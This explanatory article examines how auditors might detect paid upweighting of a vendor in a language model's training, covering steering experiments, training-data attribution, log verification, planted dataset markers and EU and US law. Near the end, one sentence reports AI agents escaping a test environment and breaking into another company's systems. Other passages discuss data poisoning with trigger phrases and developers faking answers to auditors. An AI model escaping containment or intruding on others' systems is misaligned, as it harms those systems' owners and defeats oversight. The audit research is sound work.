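Wu also tested whether the models were responding to Bitcoin's name or to the attributes listed for each asset, such as government backing or a fixed supply. They responded mostly to the attributes. Replacing the real names with "Instrument 1" and so on never moved Bitcoin by more than one place, while giving Bitcoin the attributes of a Treasury bill raised it by up to two places. An invented asset called Bitstone, with Bitcoin's attributes, ranked about where Bitcoin did.

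An auditor could run the same test on accounting software by giving Tallybrook's features to an invented vendor. If the invented vendor did as well as Tallybrook, the features would probably explain the result. If only Tallybrook did well, the model would be favouring the brand, which could be due to payment or to an ordinary good reputation.

### A feature that moves the portfolio

For the second level, Wu examined Google's Gemma 3 27B using a sparse autoencoder that split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. Wu ran 60 prompts through the model, 15 of them about Bitcoin, and looked for features that responded only to the Bitcoin prompts. One feature was active on 73% of them and on average showed no activity on prompts about other cryptocurrencies, traditional finance or unrelated subjects.

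Wu then added this feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model chose between Bitcoin and each of seven other assets. Bitcoin normally won two of the seven comparisons, but it won all seven when the feature was amplified and none when it was suppressed. None of 320 random control directions had as large an effect. Amplifying the feature also made the model more favourable to an unnamed asset with Bitcoin's attributes, so the feature does more than make the word "Bitcoin" more likely. The model still preferred the traditional alternatives to the unnamed asset.

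For the third level, the model divided a fixed budget among nine assets for each of 324 imaginary investors. Bitcoin's average share was 8.47%. Amplifying the feature raised that share by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing the feature lowered it by 4.6. Amplification raised the total share of crypto by only 1.3 points, so most of Bitcoin's gain came from other cryptocurrencies. Changing how a model internally treats one product can therefore change its advice, which is what a paying vendor would want.

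The audit shows that the models have a preference that depends on the question, and that one direction inside Gemma can shift it. It is weaker evidence about what normally produces the preference because, as Wu points out, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this feature when nobody is interfering with it. Wu found a Bitcoin-specific feature in all four sizes of Gemma 3 tested, but in the 12-billion-weight version, changing it had hardly more effect than changing a random feature.

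The audit also doesn't show where the preference came from. Any model trained on enough text about Bitcoin would probably have a feature for it, and the same is true of Tallybrook, whether or not the company had paid. Wu noticed that two Claude models both placed Bitcoin near the bottom as money and at the top as a long-term holding, and suggests shared training as one plausible reason. Testing this would require access to Claude's weights, and an auditor would still have to connect the preference to particular data.

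### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditor with versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning can learn something about the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both versions. They averaged the difference in activations across the samples at each of the first five tokens. They then identified the words most closely associated with these averaged differences, and also added the differences to the model's activations while it generated text.

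The differences showed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the researchers used unrelated text. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

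Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, get more detail from less access. Their method needs only the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. The models continue a nearly empty text, such as "The", and the method picks each token using the score

(1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(base).

With β = 1, this is the same as dividing the square of the fine-tuned probability by the base probability. Suppose at some point the base model gives "Tallybrook" a probability of 0.1% and "company" 10%, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2% and 10%. Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model would choose "company" five times as often as "Tallybrook". The adjusted scores are 0.4 for "Tallybrook" and 0.1 for "company", so the method would choose "Tallybrook" four times as often as "company".

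The researchers tried this on 20 models, each fine-tuned on documents about one set of invented facts, such as false claims about baking or Roman concrete. An AI agent read 50 generated texts per model and described what the model had learned. For 16 models, the description averaged at least 4 out of 5, where a 4 meant recovering at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The method took an average of 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for the activation-based one.

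These models had trained on documents about a single subject, and the traces seem to depend heavily on that. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the traces. They suspect the traces come from overfitting to whatever all the documents have in common. A few hundred Tallybrook examples among hundreds of thousands on other subjects would have little in common with the rest, so they would probably leave only faint traces.

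The scoring rule has a similar weakness. To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice. If fine-tuning had raised "Tallybrook" from 0.1% to 0.2% and the top choice was "company" at 10%, the rule would not consider "Tallybrook".

Even when a name from the training data appears in the recovered texts, its frequency there is a poor guide to its share of the data. The AI model that wrote the training documents often invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and between 0.31 and 1.02 times as often in the recovered texts. For the fifth, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts, so an auditor relying on the recovered texts would have overestimated her share about a hundredfold.

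### Finding a substitute for the training data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning to approximate the data it was trained on. They start with a large pool of public texts and work out how training on each one would change the base model's weights. They then choose a set of texts whose combined effect would move the base weights towards the final ones. The method assumes that the auditor has both sets of weights and knows how the developer ran the fine-tuning.

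In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to classify texts. They then pretended not to have the training data and chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as a replacement. The final model supplied the labels. These are the accuracies of new models trained on each kind of data:

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
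| Encyclopaedia categories (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The chosen passages did consistently better than random ones, so the change in the weights carries information about the data. But the method aimed to find texts that would teach a model the same thing as the real training data, and none of the chosen passages came from that data. In another test, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights did much better when trained on the chosen texts than on random ones. However, the chosen texts were almost no closer in meaning to the real data than the random texts, by the researchers' measure.

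This makes the method unsuitable for proving that a developer used a vendor's pages. If an auditor put Tallybrook's help pages in the pool and the method selected them, the developer might have trained on those pages, on Ledgerby's help pages or on a bookkeeping textbook. The method got closer to the original data when the pool contained some of it. Even then, the auditor would learn which texts fit the change in the weights, but not how many times the developer used each one.

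### Estimating each source's share

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate each source's share of the training mixture directly. Their method needs the base and fine-tuned weights, as well as labelled samples from every source that might be in the mixture.

The method works in three steps:

1. Create 15 artificial checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions, as a stand-in for the real course of training.
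2. At each one, measure how strongly training on samples from each source would pull the model towards its final weights.
3. Convert these measurements into shares, using a small neural network that has learned from practice mixtures with known shares.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT, two small, old language models, on 40 different mixtures per dataset, each with 5,000 examples. Each example belonged to one of 3 to 10 categories, such as news topics or star ratings, which stood in for sources. The table gives the average error in a category's share, in percentage points, for the version of WARP that did best overall on each model. The simple test in the table is membership inference, which estimates whether the model trained on a text from how much better the model predicts it after fine-tuning.

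| Categories | Guessing equal shares | BERT: simple test | BERT: WARP | GPT-2: simple test | GPT-2: WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

WARP had the lower average error on both models, but the simple test did better in four of the eight comparisons. The simple test had an advantage because the researchers chose its cut-off to maximise accuracy, which an auditor couldn't do without the training data. On GPT-2 with ten categories, WARP was barely better than guessing equal shares. Huang and colleagues haven't tested WARP on modern language models, which go through several kinds of training on dozens of sources.

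WARP's average error of 4.6 percentage points on BERT could be good enough to tell whether code made up 10% or 40% of a fine-tuning set, but one vendor's share is usually far smaller. Gibble's 25 examples made up 0.25% of the teacher's data, and WARP's error is 18 times that. The gap is much wider in pretraining. Suppose a developer trained on each of Tallybrook's 500 pages eight times, in a corpus the size of C4, which has 365 million passages. If the pages were of average length, the deal would raise Tallybrook's share from about 0.00014% to 0.0011%. WARP's average error is almost 5,000 times that increase.

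The error would probably be smaller for a tiny source than for one that makes up a quarter of the data, but it would have to shrink enormously. Tallybrook's pages would also move the weights in much the same direction as other pages about accounting software, so the method could easily attribute one vendor's influence to another. Pretraining also offers no earlier model to compare with, unless the developer provides a checkpoint from partway through.

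Unlike the corpus, the weights reflect any loss multiplier the developer used, which in theory gives them one advantage as evidence. A much more precise version of WARP might detect the multiplier's effect, but it couldn't distinguish a multiplier from repeated pages or a higher sampling rate. For a single vendor, none of these methods comes close to replacing the developer's sampling log and training code.

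## The records and retraining an external auditor would need

Nobody can yet work out one vendor's share of the training data from a model's weights, so an outside auditor needs the developer's records. The records needed depend on which of the four claims the auditor is trying to prove.

| Claim | Access the auditor needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers Tallybrook | Many queries, with web search and hidden instructions off | Where the preference came from |
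| Certain data caused it | Weights, checkpoints, training data and computing power for retraining | Whether anyone chose to emphasise that data |
| The developer upweighted that data | Sampling logs, mixture settings, training code and grading rubrics | Why the developer did it |
| Someone paid for this | Contracts, payment records, internal messages and testimony | Whether the payment changed the model |

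### What queries can't settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access from two deeper kinds. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

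They argue that a black-box audit depends too much on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. It also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and gives little help tracing a problem to its source. With the data and training details, an auditor can trace a problem to a choice the developer made. But they don't mention contracts or payments even in their outside-the-box category, so an auditor with everything on their list might still be unable to show that a company paid.

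*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries are easy to repeat and provide evidence about the actual system. The two positions are compatible. Queries are the right way to measure how often a model recommends Tallybrook, and training data can't replace them for that purpose.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a related trick, in which the developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers, varying the detector's access to the model, its number of queries and its size. Access to the model's internal layers helped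 most in catching the trick. But more queries and a larger detector helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for less access with more data or computing power. They didn't test access to logs, which more data or computing power probably can't replace. Many different training histories could produce a model that names Tallybrook 34% of the time, so an auditor can't determine which one occurred by running more queries.

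Cryptography may offer another way to prevent faked answers. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses the test text in a way that stops the developer from changing the checkpoint in response. The developer then proves facts about how the model processes that text, without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations covered, and checking it took less than half a second. A proof like this could show what probability a particular checkpoint gives to "Tallybrook", but not how the checkpoint came to give it.

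### Reading a sampling log

A useful sampling log would list every document the model trained on, its source and the training step that used it. Some developers may not store such a log, because their software can generate the document order from a random seed. In that case the auditor needs the seed, the data, the code and the mixture settings, which determine how often the software draws from each source.

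Counting readings is then far more sensitive than attribution. If the developer drew documents at random, averaging one reading each, Tallybrook's 500 pages would get about 500 readings, with a standard deviation of about 22. The 4,000 readings in the earlier example would be obvious. Even a 20% boost, to 600 readings, would be more than four standard deviations above the expected count, although its effect on the model might be too small to measure.

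Tallybrook's pages may have a high count without any favouritism, since the developer may have trained on all software documentation eight times to improve the model's technical answers. The auditor should therefore count how many times the model was trained on similar pages from Ledgerby and other rivals. If that count is also eight, Tallybrook received no special treatment. If it is one, the auditor should look for the change in the settings that singled out Tallybrook. Software teams usually keep a history of such changes, with dates and names, from which the auditor could learn whose messages to ask for.

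A loss multiplier or a grading rubric that favours Tallybrook won't appear in the log, so the auditor needs the training code and the judge's instructions as well. The auditor also has to know the log is genuine, since a developer could hand over an edited copy.

### Checking the log against the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data it used to train a model. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

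The most direct test is to repeat part of the training run. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly because of small differences between hardware runs, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. Repeating the whole run would take far too much computing power to do often. Choi and colleagues note that a government would need as much computing power for such audits as all the developers combined.

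A cheaper test uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to text they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, define

M(d, W) = average loss on text the model never trained on − loss on d.

M usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly declines. If a transcript shows that the model trained on a batch of documents between checkpoints 9 and 10, but M doesn't jump at checkpoint 10, that entry is probably false. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the data.

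The developer must also commit to the data in advance. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every document and combines the hashes into the random seed for the run. That seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document would produce a different order, so the developer can't edit the list afterwards without being detected. Together, the less demanding tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training, and any repeated segments add to that.

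These checks catch large lies much better than small ones. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 18 checkpoints and secretly added data to one segment. Adding as little as 5% from a different source caused a visible spike in how far the weights moved, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem. Tallybrook's 3,500 extra readings would total about 1.5 million tokens if its pages were of average length. Spread across that small run, they would add only about 0.02% to each segment, and the share would be far smaller in a commercial run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

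An auditor who already suspects Tallybrook may be able to do better. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test misses secret additions because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test, but this auditor has Tallybrook's pages. They could compute the average M for those pages at every checkpoint and look for jumps that the log doesn't explain. If the log lists one reading per page and the average jumps at several widely separated points, the log is suspect. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, M jumped again when the model trained on the same data a second time. Nobody seems to have tried this on a few hundred pages, though, and copies of the pages on other websites could cause the same pattern.

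### Traces of the training order

An auditor can check whether a training log belongs to a model even without a series of checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on later. The researchers measured the rank correlation between examples' probabilities and their positions in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation beyond chance.

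The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it reliable. With a million examples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the expected error. The traces also survive further training. In one 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens.

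The test has already exposed a false record. The developers of Pythia 2.8B-deduped, an open model that many researchers use to study training, documented that it trained on a version of its corpus without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong arising by chance) of 10⁻⁶⁰. There is no suggestion that anyone meant to deceive, but the case shows that outsiders can catch an important error in a developer's account of its data.

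An auditor couldn't use the same test on Tallybrook's pages alone. With only 500 examples, chance produces correlations of about 0.045, which would hide a true correlation of 0.01. The test could confirm that the whole log came from the right training run and still miss a few thousand deleted lines.

Cryptographic proofs of training could one day make such checks unnecessary. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, so they certify the finished checkpoint instead. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for the fine-tuning stage that are tied to the data's origin, but it notes that an audit must also establish that the developer's declared data and settings are accurate. For example, a proof that a developer trained on exactly 5,000 examples wouldn't show that Tallybrook had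 paid for 200 of them.

### Markers planted in a dataset

The owner of a dataset can prepare evidence by planting a marker before releasing the data. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), the marker is a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens. The researchers generate texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. A model trained on these texts learns to answer the secret prompt with the secret response, even though neither appears in the dataset.

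To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so an untouched model would succeed on any one token about once in 2,457 tries. If 20 secret tokens all passed, the chance of a coincidence would be

(20 / 49,136)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁸.

In the main test on a model with 1.4 billion weights, the planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The model scored about the same on standard benchmarks as it did without the markers.

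This could help an auditor if a developer denied using a vendor's licensed archive, but it wouldn't show that the developer gave the archive extra weight. The p-value measures how sure the owner can be that the model trained on the marked data, and it can be tiny even when the data had ordinary weight. Bouaziz and colleagues found that it also depends on the model's size and the length of the secret response. To estimate from a strong response how many times the model trained on the archive, the auditor would have to train comparable models with known numbers of repetitions.

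The planted texts also look like gibberish, and a standard quality filter caught all of them. The data's owner has to insert them before the data is released, so they can't help with pages that are already in a corpus. In a paid deal, the owner is the company that wants the influence to stay hidden, so planted texts are more likely to come from a publisher or data supplier outside the deal.

### Retraining at the ordinary weight

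The decisive test is to create the model that would have existed without the deal and compare it with the actual model. Qiu and Mei require this kind of comparison for trustworthy advertising in AI systems, so that someone can estimate how an answer would have differed without the commercial intervention.

The auditor would have the developer train some models on eight readings of each Tallybrook page and others on one. Random documents should replace the 3,500 missing readings so that all the models train on the same amount of text. Each run should use a different random seed. The auditor should choose the test questions before training and keep them secret until it is over.

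The ordinary weight depends on the deal. If a contractor wrote preference pairs to promote Tallybrook, their ordinary weight is zero because they wouldn't exist without the payment. If the developer added a line about Tallybrook to a grading rubric, the auditor needs to have the answers graded again without that line.

Suppose the developer trains four models of each kind. The models with the extra readings recommend Tallybrook in 34% of answers on average, and the others do so in 22%. Suppose also that the share varies between runs of the same kind with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is then

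3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 2.1 points.

The 12-point difference is more than five times the standard error, so the extra readings almost certainly raised Tallybrook's share. With only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval is fairly wide, about 7 to 17 points. If the models without the extra readings had averaged 31%, the difference would be 3 points and the interval would run from about −2 to 8. The auditor couldn't tell such an effect from chance. They would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect.

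Asking more questions wouldn't solve this problem, because with 10,000 conversations per model, the sampling error in each model's share is already less than half a point. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between training runs, which only more runs can reduce. The released model can count as one of the four with extra readings, but the auditor couldn't estimate the spread between runs by comparing it with a single rerun.

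The 3-point spread is an assumption, but checkpoints that Ai2 has published would help measure part of it. For each of two OLMo 2 models, Ai2 released three checkpoints that had trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders at the end of pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues could often tell which of the three had written a text from just 640 tokens, so even reordering about 1% of the data leaves a detectable difference. Anyone could ask these checkpoints to recommend accounting software and measure how much the answers vary.

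The developer would probably have to run the test on its own computers, which gives it another chance to cheat. Choi and colleagues' checks would be more useful for this test than for the original training run, because the auditor could require the developer to commit to the data order and save frequent checkpoints from the start.

### Smaller models and late checkpoints

An auditor could afford to repeat SFT or DPO, as the experiments that dropped whole sources from OLMo 2's preference data showed. For pretraining, the auditor would need a less expensive method, because repeating a commercial run eight times would cost too much.

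An auditor could train small models on a sample of the same corpus, but it is hard to decide how much Tallybrook text to include. If the full corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the sample has 20 billion, the sample is 500 times smaller. Keeping all 500 Tallybrook pages would make their share of the data 500 times too large, while keeping their share the same would leave only one page. The poisoning experiments with trigger phrases suggest that the number of documents matters more than their share, but this may not hold for brand preferences. In one of the brand experiments, the smallest models also kept more of a planted preference after fine-tuning than larger ones did.

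An auditor can therefore use a small model to show that Tallybrook's pages can push recommendations in the expected direction, but not to reliably estimate how far they pushed the commercial model. A null result would also be weak evidence that the pages had no effect, since a small model may be too poor at recommending software to learn the preference.

The other option is to start from a late checkpoint of the real model and repeat only the last part of training, with and without the extra readings. This keeps the model's size and most of its training history the same, but the checkpoint already contains the effect of everything before it. If the extra readings were spread evenly and the auditor repeats the last 10% of the run, only 350 of the 3,500 are in the repeated part. In the earlier illustration, where the deal raised Tallybrook's share from 20% to 33%, removing those 350 would lower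 it by only about 1.5 points, which an auditor could easily mistake for no effect.

The true drop could be larger, because models remember recent text better. Runs from the same checkpoint may also differ less from each other than runs from scratch, which would make a small effect easier to see. The auditor can't scale the result up to the whole run, because neither correction is known well enough.

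The auditor needs the log to know whether a late checkpoint is good enough to start retraining from. Developers often finish pretraining with a short phase on selected data, as Ai2 did with OLMo 2. If all of Tallybrook's extra readings came in that phase, the auditor could repeat it in full from the checkpoint just before it.

### What the law lets an auditor see

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule covers every stage of training, but models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, but it requires too little detail to expose a deal like Tallybrook's.

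Developers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they collected, so training on a page eight times wouldn't move its domain up the list. For data licensed from rights holders, they report only whether such agreements exist and whether the data is text, images or something else, not the other party's name. Under the notice, developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources".

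The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* evaluated 80 of the summaries that developers have published and found vague and incomplete information. It also cites a news report that the Commission's AI Office is investigating whether developers comply.

The Commission can get more information than the public can. According to the copy of the Act in Prighter's *Annex XI*, developers must keep technical documentation that covers where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Paid upweighting arguably belongs under the last two headings, though the text doesn't mention sampling weights. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's code of practice for these models, the Commission's AI Office gets this information only on request and must state its legal basis and purpose when it asks.

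Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models. *Article 92* allows an evaluation on two grounds, either to check compliance with the Act when other information isn't enough or to investigate systemic risks. Hidden advertising doesn't clearly fit either. The Commission would have a stronger case if it suspected that a developer had left required information out of its documentation.

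If the European Commission does open an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, model weights and "all levels of access granted to employees", and appoint independent experts to do the work. The regulation doesn't name training data or sampling logs, and it concerns access to the model, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover them. The source code, if it includes the training code, could still reveal a loss multiplier or the mixture settings.

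Advertising law offers another approach, based on the payment. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, whatever technology a company uses. The Commission's endorsement guides also call for disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as an endorser. Even if it doesn't, a company that promised independent answers and then sold influence over them could be accused of deception for breaking its promise.

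The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is made clear, and bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as editorial content or a search result. The directive protects only consumers, so it might not help a baker choosing software for a business.

None of these advertising rules mentions training data, but the authorities that enforce them have powers suited to investigating the fourth claim. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony, and EU consumer authorities can trace payments and data flows when they investigate an infringement. If they had a well-founded suspicion, they could ask for a contract with Tallybrook and for the sampling log that shows whether the developer carried it out. Journalists and academic researchers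 have no such powers and depend on leaks or the developer's cooperation.

US rules on AI safety are unlikely to fill the gap. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

### Developers' objections

Developers have an interest in keeping their data mixture secret, because it helps determine how good a model is and a rival could copy it. The Commission accepted this argument when it designed the public summary. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish the log, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor.

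Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work without taking anything away. Auditors could visit the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites, or use software that runs their tests and returns only the results. They could also develop the tests on a mock model and mock data before the developer runs them on the real ones. For a brand audit, the results could be just a table of how many times the model was trained on each vendor's pages. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests dividing an audit among several auditors, so that the one who reads the contracts doesn't need to see the weights.

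If the developer used a loss multiplier, the source code may be the only direct record of it. Developers sometimes argue that auditors don't need access to the code. Casper and colleagues quote a 2021 submission in which Google told the EU there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. That may be true of performance, but an auditor looking for purchased influence would also need to check for a loss multiplier.

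Restrictions meant to protect a developer can make an investigation much less useful. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, an auditor who counted Tallybrook's pages might not be allowed to publish the number.

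Privacy is a stronger objection when the training data includes users' conversations. An auditor of Tallybrook's influence would rarely need to read these in full, because a search on the developer's computers could return only the passages that mention accounting software, with names removed. This would work less well if the model's preference came from data unrelated to the brand, because the auditor might then need to examine or retrain on a much broader sample.

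The objection that retraining is too expensive applies mainly to pretraining. Counting pages in an existing log takes little compute, and so does repeating a small fine-tuning stage. An auditor could reserve full retraining for cases where the log already shows unexplained upweighting and the size of the effect matters, for example in setting a fine.

Copyright risk is harder to address. A complete log would show which books, articles and websites a developer had used, and a confidentiality agreement with an auditor might not stop a court from ordering its release. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia pages. An auditor could then test whether a model came from a particular training run, but couldn't count how many times Tallybrook's pages were used in training. A developer could instead commit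 to hashes of the full log, so that it couldn't alter the records later, and then disclose only those for accounting vendors. It would still have a reason to keep as few records as possible, and the AI Act's list of required documentation doesn't explicitly include sampling logs.
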